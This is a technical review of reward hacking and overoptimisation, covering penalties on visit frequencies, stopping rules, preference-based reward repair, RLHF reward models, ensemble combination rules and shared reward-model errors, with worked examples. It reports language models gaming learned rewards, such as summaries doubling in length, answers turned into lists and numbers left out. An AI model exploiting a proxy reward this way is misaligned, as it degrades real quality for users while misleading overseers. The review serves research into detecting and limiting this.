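Optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in every simulation. Optimising it with a penalty on visit frequencies always did better than the reference policy. A penalty on the action probabilities in each state did not help in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost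 no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true return.

These figures are favourable because the researchers report, for each method, the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. In the pandemic simulation, even the best strength closed only about a tenth of the gap in true return between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

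*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* compares its method with ORPO in the same simulations, also with five runs each. It selects r by training a policy for each of several values and keeping the value whose policy has the best worst-case return. The selected values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for tomatoes. The paper reports that its method achieves higher worst-case returns than ORPO and similar true returns.

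The worst-case returns are higher partly because the method trains on the quantity that the comparison measures. The evaluation also leaves out any run that includes an action the reference policy never took, so the published worst-case returns are not guarantees for the whole policy. It reports separately how often such actions occur. A second test, on the traffic and pandemic simulations, is more informative. The researchers drew 1,000 true rewards at each of several correlations and used them to score the finished policies. Their method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

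Part of ORPO's weakness came from estimating L poorly. Both methods estimate L by training a classifier to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. ORPO trained this classifier too little, so the policy still entered states that the reference policy rarely visits. Training the classifier for longer reduced this and raised the worst-case return. However, accurate estimates need many samples. The paper's bound on the error has a constant term due to the classifier's limits and a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the second term takes 16 times as many samples.

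The designer can also narrow the admissible set to weighted sums of certain features with non-negative weights, if she knows that the true reward has this form. She can then see from the resulting worst-case weights which features the policy is exploiting. This assumption strengthens the guarantee only if it is correct. In the traffic simulation, the proxy uses speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, but the true reward uses commuting time instead of speed. The version of the method that assumed the proxy's features did best when the test rewards also used those features, but less well when they used the true reward's features. The version without this assumption lost little.

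### When to stop optimising

Karwowski and colleagues use an angle where the other two papers use a correlation. The designer assumes that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, with θ at most 90 degrees, and starts training from some initial policy. Training ends as soon as the next step would raise the proxy return by less than |p| sin θ per unit of length, a stopping rule that follows from the theorem mentioned earlier.

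Up to that point, the return has never fallen under any admissible reward, but the next step would lower it under at least one. The condition for continuing is the same as x ≥ √((1−r²)χ²), with r = cos θ, except that the distance between policies is the ordinary distance between their visit counts, so the rule doesn't penalise rare states more heavily than common ones.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, and training follows the steepest path for the proxy p = [1,1.5,2], whose length |p| is 2.69.

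| Part of the path | Rooms the robot cleans more often | Rise in proxy return per unit of length | Attic, bedroom and kitchen probabilities at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All three | 2.69 | 0.75, 0.875, 1 |
| Second | Attic and bedroom | 1.80 | 0.83, 1, 1 |
| Third | Attic | 1.00 | 1, 1, 1 |

If θ is 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.70 and the robot cleans the whole house. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 1.35 and training stops before the third part. It stops there because the reward [0,1.5,2], which gives the attic no value, is only 22 degrees from the proxy, so some rewards within 30 degrees give the attic a negative value. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 1.90 and training stops after the first part.

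Karwowski and colleagues also state that the stopping point has the highest worst-case return on the path, provided the proxy return rises more and more slowly. Whether this holds depends on where we set the zero point for returns. Suppose we measure gains over the starting policy, and the true reward has length 1 and lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. The smallest gain is 0.614 at the stopping point but 0.617 if the robot goes on to clean the attic with probability 0.9. The extra cleaning lowers the return for one possible true reward, but a different one gives the smallest total gain. So the rule reliably avoids any fall in true return, but it doesn't always find the best worst case.

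In the experiments, full optimisation caused a drop in true return in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented all of these drops. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In most cases there was no drop to prevent, so it could only reduce the return. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and at worst the result is as bad as it would be without the rule.

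### Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy directly

A designer who can judge behaviour doesn't need to assume a correlation or an angle. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method in which a person compares the trained policy with the reference policy. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, shows the person pairs of trajectories (complete records of states and actions), one from each policy, and adds a correction to the proxy so that it matches the person's choices. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high, because overrated actions are the usual cause of reward hacking.

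The paper proves that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The theorem assumes that the person compares every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies and always prefers the one with lower regret. A trajectory's regret is the total expected return lost by taking its actions instead of the best ones available. The repaired proxy must also agree with every answer, using the same measure of regret.

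The trained policy is optimal for the repaired proxy, so its trajectories have no regret under that proxy, and the reference policy's trajectories have at least as much. If the policy hasn't changed since the last round, the person has already compared these trajectories, and the repaired proxy is consistent with her answers. So she never preferred a reference policy's trajectory to one from the trained policy, which means the trained policy's trajectories have no more regret under the true reward either. Averaged over a policy's trajectories, regret is the difference between the best possible return and the policy's return. The trained policy's true return is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's.

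The argument works for any true reward that would have produced the same answers. If T contains exactly those rewards, the repaired proxy satisfies the universal definition on the set of these two policies. The designer doesn't need to find out how the true reward ranks any other policies.

The experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the researchers simulated the person's answers with some random mistakes and based the preferences on return instead of regret. In the same four simulations, over three runs each, the trained policies still outperformed the reference policy. They also did at least as well as policies trained with the kinds of penalty Laidlaw and colleagues propose, which depend more on having a good reference policy. The repair method uses the reference policy only as a contrast, and it still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy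 was random, although a guarantee of doing no worse than a random policy is very weak.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to further training. In the insulin simulation, when the researchers optimised the repaired proxy for longer than they had during the repairs, the true return eventually fell.

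## What the definitions imply for training language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, so it can keep rising while the responses get worse, a form of reward hacking known as overoptimisation.

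*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats single-turn fine-tuning as a contextual bandit, a decision process in which each episode is one choice. A prompt x arrives with probability μ(x), the model writes a response y with probability π(y|x), and the response earns a reward R(x,y). Each prompt-response pair has visit count μ(x)π(y|x), and the return is the sum of μ(x)π(y|x)R(x,y) over all pairs, so it is linear in the response probabilities. If there are finitely many prompts and N possible responses to each, the probabilities can vary in n dimensions, where n is the number of prompts times (N−1).

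In this setting, a reward is trivial exactly when it depends only on the prompt. Two non-trivial rewards are equivalent exactly when multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant for each prompt turns one into the other. Comparisons between responses don't reveal these constants. In the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂))),

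so a constant added to both rewards cancels. If the model were correct and a developer knew this probability for every pair of responses, all the admissible rewards would be equivalent, and any one of them would be an unhackable proxy. In practice, she has a limited number of noisy comparisons, and many non-equivalent rewards remain admissible.

### Which classes of language models are broad

A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every response a positive probability. The set of all policies with this property is open and therefore broad. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues implies that a non-trivial learned reward is hackable on this set unless the true reward is trivial or equivalent to the learned one.

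Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. They measure how far it has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's responses. Suppose we allow only policies with a KL divergence of at most κ from a reference model that gives every response positive probability. This class is broad for any positive κ, because the divergence is zero at the reference model and changes continuously around it, so the class contains every policy close enough to the reference.

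For example, suppose the reference model gives a concise, a long and an off-topic answer with probability 1/3 each. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0. If the three probabilities change by −0.02, +0.03 and −0.01, the proxy return rises by 0.005 but the true return falls by 0.01. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.002.

A limit κ on the divergence restricts how much true return the model can lose. Let G be the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. By Pinsker's inequality, the true return of any policy in the class is within G√(κ/2) of the reference model's. If κ is 0.02, this is a tenth of G. Once κ reaches 2, the bound equals G and doesn't rule out any loss, and training often reaches much larger divergences. The chi-squared guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues can be more informative, but the developer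 has to know how strongly the proxy and true rewards correlate.

A penalty is also looser than a fixed limit. If proxy rewards vary by at most H and the penalty is β times the divergence, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a divergence of at most H/β. With any more, its penalised reward would be lower than the reference model's. With H = 1 and β = 0.01, this bound is 100.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, gives one fixed response to each prompt. There are finitely many such policies, so the true reward can have unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to it. But even a reward model that ranks the responses to each prompt correctly can be hackable. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has a good and a bad response. The true reward of the good response is higher by 1 for the first prompt and by 3 for the second, but the reward model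 scores it higher by 2 and 1. A policy that answers only the first prompt well then has a higher proxy return than one that answers only the second well, but a lower true return. Fully optimising the proxy would still lead to both good responses.

Best-of-n sampling produces another finite set of policies, one for each n. The model writes n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy return rises with n unless all the responses have the same score, so the proxy is hackable on this set exactly when the true return falls at some point as n grows. Experiments that plot true return against n test for such a fall. Unhackability on this set is a much weaker condition than unhackability on a broad class of policies.

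### Networks with fewer parameters than responses

A real network can't produce every combination of response probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁰³ possible responses of 256 tokens, far more than the number of parameters in any network. The combinations a network can produce form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. This surface contains no open set in n dimensions, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

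Hackability still follows if the gradients of the two returns disagree at some setting of the parameters. This is a short deduction, and it adapts the gradient proof from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* to parameters instead of action probabilities. Let g and h be the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the parameters θ. Suppose both are non-zero and neither is a positive multiple of the other. Then the direction

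v = g/|g| − h/|h|

satisfies g·v > 0 and h·v < 0, by the same calculation as in the proof of Theorem 1. For a small enough t, the network with parameters θ + tv has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the network with parameters θ − tv. The pair is therefore hackable. The argument requires only that we can vary the parameters slightly in every direction.

To see when the gradients could agree, we can use the standard formula for the gradient of the return, which GX-Chen and colleagues also use. It is the average of R(x,y)∇log π(y|x) over prompts and responses. So g = ch for some positive c exactly when the average of

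(P(x,y) − cR(x,y)) ∇log π(y|x)

is zero. This gives one equation per parameter and only one free number, c. A network with a billion parameters would have to satisfy a billion equations, and would have to do so at every setting where both gradients are non-zero. This can happen if the proxy's errors concern only distinctions that the network can't represent. It is unlikely for a learned reward model with many kinds of error, but no general theorem excludes it.

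A proxy and a true reward can be a hackable pair even if their gradients always agree in direction. Suppose a single parameter shifts a model's probability from response U to response V, and then from V to W. The proxy rewards of U, V and W are 0, 2 and 1, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Both returns rise on the way to V and fall afterwards, but moving from U all the way to W raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 while lowering the true return from 1 to 0.

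A small training step along g lowers the true return only if the angle between g and h is more than 90 degrees, but any angle above zero makes the pair hackable. Training on a reward model can therefore improve the language model for a long time even if the reward model is hackable everywhere.

### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

A developer who is unsure of the true reward can train several reward models and combine their scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a weighted combination as more practical than searching for a perfect reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three rules for combining the scores. If we treat the reward models in the ensemble as the admissible set, each rule resembles one of the definitions.

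| Rule | Score of a response | Closest definition | Can the score rise while the return falls under every reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | Mean-reward | No |
| Minimum | Lowest score | Worst-case-return | Yes, if one response replaces a mixture of responses |
| Variance penalty | Average score minus λ times the variance of the scores | Between the two | Yes, even if one response replaces another |

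Averaging the reward models gives the mean reward under a prior that assigns each model the same probability, so the average passes the mean-reward and common-harm definitions. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that ordinary training on a distribution of rewards often collapses to average behaviour. This happens because expected return is linear in the reward, so its average over the distribution depends only on the mean reward.

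Coste and colleagues take the minimum separately for each response, so it only resembles the worst-case return W. Suppose two reward models score response A at 3 and 0, B at 0 and 3, and C at 1 and 1. A policy that chooses A or B by coin toss has a return of 1.5 under both reward models, but its average minimum score is 0. Always choosing C raises the average minimum score to 1 but lowers the return under both reward models to 1. So the minimum fails the common-harm definition, which the mean passes.

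Taking the minimum for each response is practical because it gives an ordinary reward that standard methods can optimise. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that objectives such as W, which apply a non-linear function to expected returns, typically have no unbiased gradient estimate from samples. But with such an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so training on the minimum can't make the model hedge between responses as W sometimes would.

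Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward. If this holds for every response, the average minimum score is a lower bound on the true return. But the true return can still fall while this lower bound rises. In the last example, if the first reward model is exactly right, the true return falls from 1.5 to 1 while the minimum score rises from 0 to 1.

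The variance penalty can reject a response that every reward model scores higher than the alternative. Suppose five reward models all score one response at 0.9, while four of them score another at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The second response has an average of 2 and a variance of 4. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, its penalised score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The first response has no variance and keeps its score of 0.9, so it is chosen. The penalty lowers a response's score when the reward models' scores for it differ, even if they all rank it first.

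The zero point matters again, because reward models may differ in the constant they add to all scores for the same prompt. The minimum is then biased towards the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the constants don't affect how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

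GX-Chen and colleagues use reward uncertainty to encourage variety instead of caution. Their method samples several responses and, for each possible reward function, counts only the best one. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the other. Under the mean reward, every mixture of the two responses has the same return, 0.5. With two samples, the new objective gives 0.5 to a policy that always writes the same response and 0.75 to one that chooses by coin toss. The coin-toss policy also has the highest worst-case return here. The objective is better suited to serving users who have different tastes or can pick from several answers than to avoiding bad answers, because one good sample earns the full score.

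### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues needed a known true reward, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed, and then optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement.

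Best-of-n sampling was tested with n up to 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. The gold score never fell when the proxy was the ensemble's minimum or its variance-penalized score, so as far as the measurements show, both proxies were unhackable on this finite set of policies. When the proxy was the ensemble's mean, the gold score fell if the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it.

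The researchers also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that updates the language model in small steps. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

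Training on the mean went wrong partly because it moved the language model towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value during PPO training on the mean, but rose by only about 20% under a variance penalty. Some overoptimisation remained under the minimum, perhaps because all five reward models overrated the same responses, or because the minimum rose while the true reward fell, as in the example with U, V and W.

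### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on human preferences. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. But in the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

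Ensembles worked better when their reward models were more diverse. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, averaging five from different pretraining runs produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The researchers found that taking the minimum worked less well overall, although the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for summarisation with smaller reward models.

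They then looked for hacks that survived in the most diverse ensembles, and found five:

- A dialogue assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that these summaries shared with their source, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, also doubled.
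- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers.

The ensembles did not prevent these changes because every member scored them as improvements. In this report's terms, the true reward lay outside the admissible set. Suppose a direct answer has a true reward of 2 and a list has a true reward of 1. Three reward models score the direct answer at 1.9, 2 and 2.1, and the list at 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score are all higher for the list. If the admissible set consists of the three reward models, each of these proxies passes all six definitions on the two responses, yet each is hackable against the true reward, because the definitions do not cover rewards that the designer has left out of the set.

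Adding caution doesn't help here, since every reward model is equally confident. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near their training examples but underestimate it far from them, where optimisation takes the language model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also warns that all members of an ensemble may make consistent errors on unfamiliar responses.

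Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. They write each score as the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error. Take any function of the response that averages zero for each prompt. Adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error changes the true quality, but not the scores or the disagreement between them. No rule for combining the scores can therefore distinguish the two cases.

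They also calculate how little extra reward models help when errors are correlated. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². In one of the paper's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

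Picking the response with the highest average score makes the remaining error more harmful. If the error's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score overstates the best of K responses by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, apart from the prompt's constant. For σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and K = 32, this limit is 2.04 with five reward models and 1.86 with infinitely many. If the five models' errors were independent, it would be 1.18.

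Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules on school mathematics problems, where an exact check of the answer supplies the true reward. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems. The minimum and the variance penalty each gave 10.8%, which is one more problem, and the best single reward model gave 7.5%. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule missed a correct answer on most of the problems that had one. A single task with so few successes can't show that the rules are equally good, but the results don't suggest that cautious rules make up for reward models that share the same errors.

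*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving a reward less weight when value estimates or human annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robots. The method explicitly assumes that disagreement bounds the expected error in the reward. This assumption fails when the estimates or annotators share an error, because disagreement can then be close to zero where the error is largest.

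New evidence can correct an error that the reward models share. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated RLHF four times. In each round, a gold model compared new responses from the latest language model, and the researchers trained a new reward model. Training it on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using only the latest one, although taking either the mean or the minimum of their rewards worked considerably better with larger reward models.

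In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. New comparisons help because they cover the responses that training has started to favour, so they can rule out reward models that overrate those responses. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method used.

### A warning about guarantees or a forecast of harm

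The formal results mean that a learned reward can't be treated as safe to optimise without limit. The theorem still applies when reward models are combined, because their mean, minimum or variance-penalised score is itself a single reward function. Skalse and colleagues conclude that using a reward function to give an AI system a narrow task can conflict with the aim of making it act on human values. The experiments also support caution, since overoptimisation occurred even with ensembles and repeated rounds of feedback. The information bound discussed earlier suggests that a proxy fixed in advance may need a great deal of information to be safe.

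A critic can reply that a yes-or-no standard based only on rankings is of little use for judging how much is lost in practice. It puts a single noisy reward model in the same category as an ensemble whose final gold score is 75% higher. It also doesn't account for the KL penalty of 0.01 that stopped the gold score from falling in Coste and colleagues' experiments. A developer choosing between training methods needs to know how large these differences are, which she can't learn from the theorem.

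The two positions are compatible because the first is about what a developer can guarantee and the second is about what she should expect. The theorem gives her a reason to limit optimisation and keep checking the results, but she has to find the right limit by measurement.

Measuring the loss is difficult because the judge in these experiments is often another learned model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models missed some of the reward hacking that a separate language model detected. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. These researchers also trained language models that were small by current standards, so the losses may differ in size in the systems that developers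 now deploy.
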